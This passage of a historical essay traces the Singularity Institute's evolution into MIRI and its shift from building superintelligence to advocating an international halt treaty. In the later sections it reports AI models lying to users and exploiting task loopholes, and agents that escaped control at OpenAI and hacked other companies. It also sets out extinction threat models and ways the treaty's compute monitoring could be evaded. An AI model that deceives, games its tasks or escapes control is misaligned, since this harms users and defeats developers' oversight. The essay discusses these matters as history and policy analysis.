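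The proposal also requires people to trust the AI's predictions of what they would want. Yudkowsky wrote that between humans, if someone hears the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are too ready to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". He thought an AI needed different precautions. It would sometimes act on wishes that a person does not yet have, and the person could not easily tell a correct prediction from a mistaken one. He proposed that a young AI should never guess. If the spread and muddle were too great, it should ask a programmer or shut itself down. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt had to "fail visibly and safely".

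He thought that choosing a goal for an AI was easier than making sure it pursued the goal its designers meant. He gave the example of an AI that learns to make people smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until somebody solved that problem, he wrote, the designers' intentions would be irrelevant to what happened. He also had no method for the extrapolation, and wrote that an AI would take a complete description of Fred's brain and do "something complicated" with it.

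## From the Singularity Institute to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2004 to 2013

The institute's public statements took years to reflect Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002. On 1 October of that year, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced two new introductions, "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity", which replaced an older text that Yudkowsky called outdated. The upgrade also added a page entitled "Why Small Donations Matter" and twelve short articles, including one about activism.

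A blogger later copied the first introduction as *What is the Singularity?* (2010). The copy names no author, but it refers to "our" paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which Yudkowsky had drafted by the spring of 2002. It defines the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", whether through AI, genetic engineering or a direct link between brains and computers. Under this definition, creating one mind well beyond the human range would be enough, even if that mind never improved itself.

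The case for expecting such a mind starts with speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and computer chips already ran ten million times faster. A mind sped up a millionfold would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through all the time since Socrates in under 22 hours. But the writer thought better thinking mattered more than faster thinking, and argued that it might not be very hard to achieve, because human DNA differs from a chimpanzee's by only about 1.6%, or at most twelve million bytes of extra "software". This shows that the difference is small, but not that it is easy to find, since even a short password can take centuries to guess.

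The introduction does not cover how the new mind would treat people. Its definition of a Singularity would include a machine that killed everyone. In April 2004 the blogger Nicolas Nova (Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*) copied the institute's description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". This was the principle of Activism in its purest form. Taken literally, it was a looser commitment than the institute's exempt purpose, which was still to create a Friendly AI. The founders presumably meant a friendly Singularity, as Brian Atkins had said in 2000.

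### Kurzweil's Singularitarian

Ray Kurzweil, a much more famous writer, used the word to mean something else. In June 2002 Ben Goertzel suggested on the SL4 list that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction by helping people understand it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil only wanted to convince audiences that it would happen. Yudkowsky argued that Kurzweil never said people could improve its chances because that would mean admitting it might fail without them.

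Yudkowsky based this partly on two remarks. In a discussion with Vinge, Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI in 2029, but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. At a Foresight meeting, Yudkowsky had asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. In both remarks, superhuman minds are another product of a continuing trend. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's Singularity was just ordinary technological progress. He called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and his own side "people with a cause". He thought Kurzweil's fame probably helped the cause, since curious readers might find the institute, but he felt it would be dishonest to help spread ideas he knew to be untrue.

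The institute had fewer scruples. In *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director since March 2004, offered a signed advance copy of Kurzweil's new book to anyone who gave $200. Kurzweil promised to add $200 for each of the first five donors.

In an excerpt Emerson included in the mailing, Kurzweil describes a "singularitarian" as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. He dropped Yudkowsky's requirements that a Singularitarian want the Singularity and work for it. The mailing also carried praise for the book from Bill Joy, who advocated giving up dangerous research. Joy had reflected on the subject, so he could have been a Singularitarian in Kurzweil's sense while trying to prevent what Yudkowsky's Singularitarians were working for.

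The change follows from Kurzweil's view of the Singularity as a future period of extremely rapid technological change. If a "law of accelerating returns" brings that period about, nobody has to build anything on purpose, and individuals need only prepare for it.

Emerson's description of the institute had also changed, to a think tank "for the study and advancement of beneficial artificial intelligence and ethical cognitive enhancement". Ethical cognitive enhancement means making people more intelligent by acceptable methods. Sixteen months earlier, the institute's sole stated aim had been to create the Singularity.

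### Three schools

From 2006 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at which Kurzweil was a regular attraction. The second one, in September 2007, drew about 600 people to San Francisco. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, described three schools of thought in his report on it for the magazine *Reason*. On 30 September the Singularity Institute posted Yudkowsky's own account of them, "Three Major Singularity Schools". In it, Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim:

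| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so we should expect more of it than we have seen so far | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what such a mind will do without being as intelligent as it is | Vinge |
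| Intelligence Explosion | More intelligent minds will be better at increasing intelligence | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and superintelligence soon follows | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting what Vinge's school thinks nobody can predict, and assuming a steady pace where Good's school expects a sudden jump. It annoyed him that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste". It annoyed him more that some newspaper readers learned about none of them, and heard only that some nerds had a "geek religion".

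He compared his own school's strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total. If each leads to 1.1 more, the number of improvements per round reaches about 117 after fifty rounds and keeps growing until it meets a physical limit. The outcome depends on whether the real figure is above or below 1, and he had no measurement of it.

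Yudkowsky moved away from part of the creed when he sided with Good instead of Vinge. In the Principles he had relied heavily on the failure of prediction, and the 2002 introduction still promised "no predictions at all" about a world with greater minds in it. On the front page of his later website, he asked readers to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. For the same reason, a mind that can rewrite itself would tend to keep the goals it started with, so the goals of the first such mind might determine the future. On this view, a person can predict something about the outcome without foreseeing the steps, as a weak chess player can predict that a chess computer will win without knowing its moves. Friendly AI needs at least this much foresight, because the designers of an absolutely unpredictable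 superintelligence could not know whether any of their precautions would help.

Yudkowsky also wrote there that "Singularity" had once had a much narrower meaning and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". His own kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's Law, "so forget the word". The remark is hard to date. The page uses the name the institute took in 2013, but so does the online text of a 2007 talk, so somebody evidently updated the old pages. He declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers both the Plan and the Principles, where he had carefully defined "Singularitarian".

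### From creating to ensuring

The institute's tax returns changed more slowly than its publicity. From 2000 to 2006 the exempt purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. Timelines quotes the three versions that followed:

| Returns | Building an AI | Safety and benefit | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2009 | "To develop" an artificial general intelligence | It should be "safe, stable and self-modifying" | Foster a research community for general AI and for "Safe and Friendly" AI |
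| 2010 to 2012 | To develop the "theory and particulars" of a self-improving AI | It should be "safe", and humanity should be likelier to survive "future technological advances" | Foster a research community for safe general AI |
| From 2013 | "As necessary, implement" a smarter-than-human intelligence | Its creation should have "a positive impact", and its goals should be "humane" and "stable" | Do research, raise awareness and give advice |

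In 2007 the institute added the word "safe" to its return, but the same return also committed it to encouraging research on artificial general intelligence without that qualifier. Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", became the institute's director of research that year, and in 2008 a grant from the institute helped to start OpenCog, an open-source AI project that he led. Funding OpenCog was closer to the Plan, which had envisaged volunteer programmers and an industry of helpers, than anything the institute had done since it cancelled Flare. Encouraging research on general AI could also have led to a dangerous system sooner. In 2010, the year Goertzel stepped down, the institute narrowed the wording to research on "safe" general AI.

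The 2010 version was the first to mention human survival, and its phrase about technological advances covers more than AI. The change from developing an AI to developing its "theory and particulars" is also a retreat, though a vague one, since the particulars of a safe AI might include a working system. Yudkowsky had concluded by about the end of 2002 that he did not know how to build a safe AI, so the return lagged his view by about eight years.

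The 2013 purpose was the first to make building an AI conditional. The institute did not define "as necessary", but the most natural reading is that it would build a superintelligence only if it could not rely on anybody else to build a good one. Another group's success would fulfil this purpose, though it would not have fulfilled the original one. The new purpose was also compatible with a long delay before anyone created such a mind. The commitment to build has not entirely disappeared, since the charity directory Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research* still gives the full 2013 wording.

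The institute had stopped mentioning the construction of an AI in its publicity much earlier. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) describes the institute's aim as making it more likely that the promise of AI would be realised "for the benefit of everyone", which restates the principle of Globalism in plain language. A notice for that year's Summit, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), describes an institute "for the study of safe advanced AI". Two years later the Singularity Institute (2009) was "devoted to studying the benefits and risks of advanced technologies". A reader of these notices would not have guessed that the institute's tax-exempt purpose was to develop an AI. Yudkowsky was more open about this purpose, and remarked in 2007 that venture capitalists sometimes asked how the institute would commercialise a true AI if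 it built one.

The 2013 mission first appeared, almost word for word, in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), which said that smarter-than-human intelligence should "benefit society". The plan lists safety first among its values and compares it to the extra strength that engineers build into a bridge. Its three strategies are to solve research problems, to gather people and money, and to run the organisation better. One of its priorities, research on "creating a positive singularity", keeps the old term but adds "positive", whereas any smarter-than-human mind would have met the 2002 definition.

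### Will eternal life be boring?

None of these purposes describes the good future. Yudkowsky (2002) had attempted a description before the institute began to change its wording, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, where he asked whether people who lived for ever would run out of things to enjoy. If so, Apotheosis, the hope of endless life and growth for everyone, would not be worth much.

His answer was that a complex new problem is fun. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube enjoys working out the solution, but once they know the method, the next cube is merely relaxing. A more intelligent mind would get bored with human puzzles sooner, because it would recognise more of them as the same puzzle. Yudkowsky thought it would gain more than it lost, since humans have outgrown the problems that occupy apes and have found a much larger supply of their own. He added that the number of possible problems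 grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions, doubling with each extra binary digit. But most long strings of digits describe nothing that anybody would enjoy, and he admitted that he could not yet prove that fun grows in the same way.

If he was right, endless life and endless growth depend on each other. A mind of fixed size can have only a finite number of different thoughts, so over unlimited time it would have to repeat itself, and only a mind that keeps growing could go on finding new problems.

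Yudkowsky rejected stimulating the brain's pleasure centre as a short cut. He wanted people to redesign their emotions so that each step towards solving a problem felt rewarding, just as we enjoy tasting and chewing food rather than only getting a burst of pleasure for the calories. He found altruism a harder problem, because in a safe world nobody would need rescuing. He considered letting people stay slightly unhappy about something they could not manage alone, such as conquering a kingdom in an online game, so that someone who loved them could help. He was not sure that a good future should contain even that much unhappiness.

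He wrote this while he still took objective morality seriously, and he warned that if an objective morality existed, fun might have nothing to do with it, which would make the essay "totally irrelevant". Five years later, "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism" included no such warning. Yudkowsky began it with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line. He wrote that everyone agrees we should save her, and that nobody should need a different rule for a person of 95 or 120 who is dying of old age. He defined transhumanism as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound". He was now arguing from moral truths that everybody already knows, as Bostrom had done against him in 1998.

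Yudkowsky challenged anyone who disagreed to name the exact age at which a longer life stops being good. This challenge is weaker than it looks, because somebody could believe that a life can be long enough without being able to name the age, just as some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the start of baldness. His argument works better against people who would refuse treatment to the old merely because they are old.

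He later replaced the first essay with a sequence of posts on LessWrong, the forum he had started in 2009. He still hoped a superintelligence would make endless life and growth possible, but he no longer treated them as something to give up if it discovered a higher good.

### The sale and the new name

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had bought the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil had co-founded the university with backing from Google and NASA. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the university.

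Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since 2011, explained the sale in its *December 2012 Newsletter*. He wrote that the institute had mostly been building a movement for twelve years, and that it could now hire researchers from among its supporters if it had the money. Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The month before, Yudkowsky and three other researchers had spent a week in Berkeley on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI, partly to find out how large such a team should be. They estimated that their results were enough for one to three papers.

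Muehlhauser's history simplifies what happened. In 2000 the founders set out to build a superintelligence, not a movement, and both of his examples, the Summit and LessWrong, began in 2006 or later. Elsewhere in the newsletter, the Singularity Institute claimed to have argued since its founding that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity. But in the Plan, Yudkowsky was mainly worried about nanotechnology.

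On 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its new name, citing the agreement with Singularity University and its own market research. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and had warned that its activities could change. The institute therefore wanted a name as general as those of university departments, and it liked the emphasis on research. It told supporters that its mission "remains the same". The mission was the same as in 2011, but it differed from the one on the institute's website in 2004.

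Most LessWrong readers who commented on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* approved of the change. One reported that people in the pub who recognised the old name would say "ah, Kurzweil!" Another said almost everyone outside the two organisations' circles, including nearly every journalist, confused them. Some thought "Singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. One joked that the full name should have been the Singularity Institute "for or against" AI, "depending on which seems like a better idea at the time". Another wanted to replace "Singularitarian" too, preferably with a word people could repeat correctly.

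On 28 February 2013, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* introduced a new website that displayed the institute's research prominently on the home page. By August, Singularity University was running singularity.org, the institute's old address.

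## From building superintelligence to asking for a halt, 2013 to 2026

Under its new name, MIRI at first worked mainly on mathematics. Its Agent Foundations programme was about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and keep its goals while rewriting itself. In 2017 the institute moved most of its effort to more engineering-heavy work on alignment, the modern name for the problem Yudkowsky had called Friendly AI. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

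### The change of strategy

Both remarks appear in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, published in January 2024. He announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The institute now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from malicious or careless users.

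Bourgon gave two reasons. Hope of a technical solution had fallen, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. The public had also taken the danger more seriously than the institute had predicted, notably after Yudkowsky, writing in *TIME* in March 2023, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Bourgon thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

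Bourgon writes frankly that the founders wanted an AI more intelligent than humans as soon as they could get it, because they assumed it would also be more moral. By his account, Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. The texts of the 1990s confirm that Yudkowsky made the assumption, but Bourgon leaves out the forecast of nanowar, which was the main reason for hurrying. His date also fits Yudkowsky's thinking better than it fits the institute's tax returns, which committed it to developing an AI for years afterwards. Bourgon also writes that the institute has tried "throughout its history" to help humanity through the transition safely, but this is hard to reconcile with the Plan, in which Yudkowsky said humanity was in no position to be picky about the kind of Singularity it got.

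One staff member added a dissenting footnote saying that they thought the institute was better at research than at campaigning, and that they expected more from influencing the laboratories than from regulation over the next one to three years. A reader predicted that the institute would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work. The prediction about political influence now looks too pessimistic. MIRI reports that by the autumn of 2026, AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, though it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed.

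The institute's language became blunter. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave its objective as "Shut it Down". In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended research on the most capable AI.

### The case against present methods

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a wide public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's longer account of its position, argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a mind that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal.

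The step about wrong goals depends on how companies make AI. The programmers of a seed AI would have written its goals into the code. Today a company trains a network by automatically adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the outputs improve. Nobody can tell from these numbers why the system made a particular choice, or set them by hand to give it a chosen goal. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI, he told den Otter that he would not trust any mind whose source code he could not see, and a modern AI would not have met that standard.

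The main evidence on the other side is that existing AIs mostly behave well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how much this matters. The institute's researchers reply that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Worse examples had appeared by the book's first anniversary. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control what they train, but weaker evidence for extinction, because people survived them and could learn from them. The book's conclusion also depends on the claim that nobody will get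 a second chance with a superintelligence.

Publicity has made the institute's past look more consistent than it was. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (New York Times, 2025) describes Yudkowsky as having spent two decades telling people that building powerful AI is a terrible idea. Two decades before the article, the institute's tax-exempt purpose was to build one. Yudkowsky was already warning that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, but he presented this as a reason to support his own project.

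### The proposed agreement

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), institute researchers Barnett and Scher compared four ways governments might respond to AI: light regulation much like today's, a national project to gain sole control of AI development, a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects, and an "Off Switch and Halt". They thought only the halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The off switch is the legal and technical ability to stop AI development, which governments could prepare before they agreed to use it.

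In September the institute also rejected a single project under tight international control with all others banned. It wrote that by far the most likely outcome "is that we all die". Such a project would be much more careful than the one Yudkowsky proposed in the Plan, so the institute now rejects a safer version of its founders' original goal.

That November, the institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use at the time, took about four times the upper limit. Members would also have to keep any group of more than sixteen top-grade chips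 in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone cheating with one small hidden cluster would therefore make little progress, though many clusters working together could make much more.

Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing AIs, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. In a newsletter, MIRI (2026) lists testing what AI models can do as a third verification task. The halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues admit that this would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. Forgoing useful AI could be by far the greatest loss, because it includes whatever a good superintelligence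 might have done about the deaths that Yudkowsky put at 150,000 a day.

### Rogue states and secret projects

Under the principle of Nonsuppression, Singularitarians did not try to ban other people's technologies. The institute now wants a worldwide ban on the technology it was founded to create. A demand for roughly the same thing on the Transtopian web page in 1999 provoked Yudkowsky into proposing the principle. The conversation in which he proposed it began when Edwin Evans asked about banning nanotechnology. MIRI lists an Edwin Evans, possibly the same man, among the ten donors who have each given it at least $500,000.

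Yudkowsky argued on practical grounds that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. Scher and colleagues agree that a one-sided ban would fail. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the coalition to bring in nearly every other country by offering members security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctioning those that refuse to join. This answers the objection in Yudkowsky's wartime example, in which one side abstains while its enemy goes ahead.

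The plan is feasible only because AI did not develop as Yudkowsky expected. In 2000 he thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity given enough time. No inspector could have found every group that small, so on his assumptions he had good reason to think a ban would fail. Frontier AI turned out to require thousands of expensive chips, which governments can look for because a few companies make them and they use a great deal of electricity.

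In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the computing power needed to match an existing AI might be falling sixtyfold a year. At that rate, an AI that now takes a hundred times the draft treaty's upper limit to train would fit under it in a little over a year. The draft therefore bans research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can work on algorithms without a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods could make the treaty less effective, and say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

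In *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. This is less of a reversal than it seems, since in 1999 he had wanted Zyvex to conquer the world to stop nanotechnology from spreading. He had always accepted coercion to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, but he now supports it to prevent the technology from being created.

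His Prisoner's Dilemma argument failed along with the practical argument, because the truce he had proposed made sense only if bans do not work.

### Fear that spreads

Yudkowsky had also warned against asking Congress to regulate anything, because the law would soon cover every advanced technology. He called "future panic" the greatest danger and thought that suppression could only make it worse. In November 2023, Bourgon (2023) addressed a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in a *Written statement*. Two years later, MIRI (2025) reported that Bourgon had testified to the Canadian House of Commons and that its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington.

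The institute proposes banning only superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous. People could keep using today's AI, and the treaty would limit only research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

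This doesn't fully answer the warning. Sixteen of the relevant chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the monitoring would reach universities and ordinary companies as well as the leading laboratories. The authors list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the drawbacks, though they think the present course carries more.

The institute also benefits from the kind of spread that Yudkowsky feared. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would help against unemployment, war and misuse, so people may support it without believing in a hostile superintelligence. In *Announcing* (2026), MIRI introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, partly in the hope that its readers will then listen to the argument about extinction. A coalition built this way may well ask for broader laws than the institute wants.

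In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) argues that a handful of the largest companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of it. He worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking than about a rogue superintelligence. His objection is stronger against licensing, which could leave a few approved companies in business, than against a halt, which would stop those companies first. It still partly applies to the treaty, because whoever owns the best AIs when the halt begins would face no new competitors.

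In November 2026 the institute started a campaign, donotaccept.ai, with advertising in New York and a video that it meant to show in cinemas. Bourgon said that "the public never agreed to the risks". This appeal to consent is a change from the Plan, where Yudkowsky considered it somewhat moot whether to tell "the average guy". The campaign relies more on emotion than on argument. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong reader rcc (2026) complained that the video does not explain what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone, and so only persuades people that extinction is bad.

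### Trusting one's own judgement

Yudkowsky's ethical argument was that he could not presume to know better than the people developing a dangerous technology. The institute now treats uncertainty as a reason to halt development. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that other industries take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. A government could accept this argument without trusting anyone at the institute. But as Bostrom's timing model shows, even a large risk is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it.

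The institute's own estimates are much higher than 10%, and they do depend on its judgement. Yudkowsky once told the Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites his earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* wrote that Yudkowsky had also been wrong to expect a small group to write a seed AI, had mocked the neural networks that succeeded instead, and had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power.

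The failed nanotechnology forecast damages the creed more than the case for a halt, because it was his main reason for hurrying. His mistakes about AI matter more to the case for a halt. They show that he did not foresee how people would build AI, and they make his 99.5% figure unwise to rely on. They do not refute the argument about present methods, which starts from how neural networks work.

### Smarter people first

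The institute hasn't given up on superintelligence. *The Problem* still includes Good's intelligence explosion and the comparison of computer chips with neurons that the institute used in 2002. It also gives a newer example of speed, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in three days without studying human games and became better than any human player. Bourgon expects "unprecedented levels of prosperity" if humanity gets through the transition safely. In a footnote he writes that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built a superintelligence.

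Officials may be unable to tell when it has become safe to end a halt. Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build an AI from scratch and instead work on enhancing human intelligence or copying whole human brains into computers. He thought this work was far less risky and that officials could more easily judge whether it had succeeded. Bourgon says that Soares and Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should leave the problem to enhanced humans.

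This is very close to what den Otter wanted in 1998. Yudkowsky told him then that enhancement would take at least a decade and that the first enhanced humans would build an AI anyway. The plan now depends on a halt long enough for enhancement to be developed, and on the enhanced humans then building the AI. Yudkowsky still believes that greater minds will see what we cannot, but he no longer wants the first of them to be a machine.

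One reader of Bourgon's update thought that uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away. Another doubted that an uploaded person would be safe, since even the nicest human, running for millions of subjective years with enormous power, might destroy everyone by accident. Someone replied that such a mind would also be much better at avoiding accidents, and suggested uploading many people and improving them slowly, so that nobody got far ahead. This plan would reduce the danger but require the same kind of worldwide coordination as the halt.

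Yudkowsky expressed a similar view of present-day people in an August 2026 debate with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) quotes him as saying that aligning a superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving strongly disagreed.

### Who argues for speed now

By late 2026 some laboratory leaders were asking for the means to slow down. In June, Anthropic wrote in a passage MIRI reprinted that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

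The companies are nevertheless still trying to build superintelligence, and their reasons resemble those in the Principles. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. Yudkowsky made a similar point under Solidarity, where he wrote that sooner or later someone would create a superintelligence. People also still argue that superintelligence would save lives, and the argument appears in the summary of Bostrom's 2026 paper by Anthropic's Jack Clark.

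Accelerationists want AI to advance without restraint. Guillaume Verdon, the best known of them, posts as Beff Jezos and runs a company called Extropic. He and Soares both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They agree that Anthropic is inconsistent, but Soares wants it to stop building, while Verdon objects to its warnings.

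Others accept the danger but think it is too early for a pause. Patel quotes one side of the November debate as saying, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed, however, that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a treaty will be needed.

The arguments behind the present race resemble the creed's, but the resemblance is not evidence that they came from it. The argument for building superintelligence quickly predates Yudkowsky. As jefftk (2026) points out in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good began his paper of the 1960s by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Anyone could have taken the argument from Good or worked it out alone. Extropic's name recalls the Extropians, but that shows at most that Verdon knew the word.

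Yudkowsky's personal influence is better documented. Shane Legg argued with him online in 2008, before co-founding DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI. But Legg was replying to a post in which Yudkowsky explained why he had stopped, and Altman did not mention the Principles or the Plan. It is only a supposition that either man took his reasons for building AI from the creed.
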